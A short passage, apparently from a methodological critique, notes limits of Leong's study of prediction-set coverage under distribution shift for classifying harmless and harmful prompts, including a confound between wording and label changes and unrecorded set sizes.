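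Leong didn't measure whether the reduction restores coverage under the other shifts. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones were harmful, so the test mixes a change in wording with a change in labels. Leong also didn't record the size of the label sets, so some of the added coverage may come from sets that contain both labels. Those sets always include the right answer but leave the operator to choose between them.
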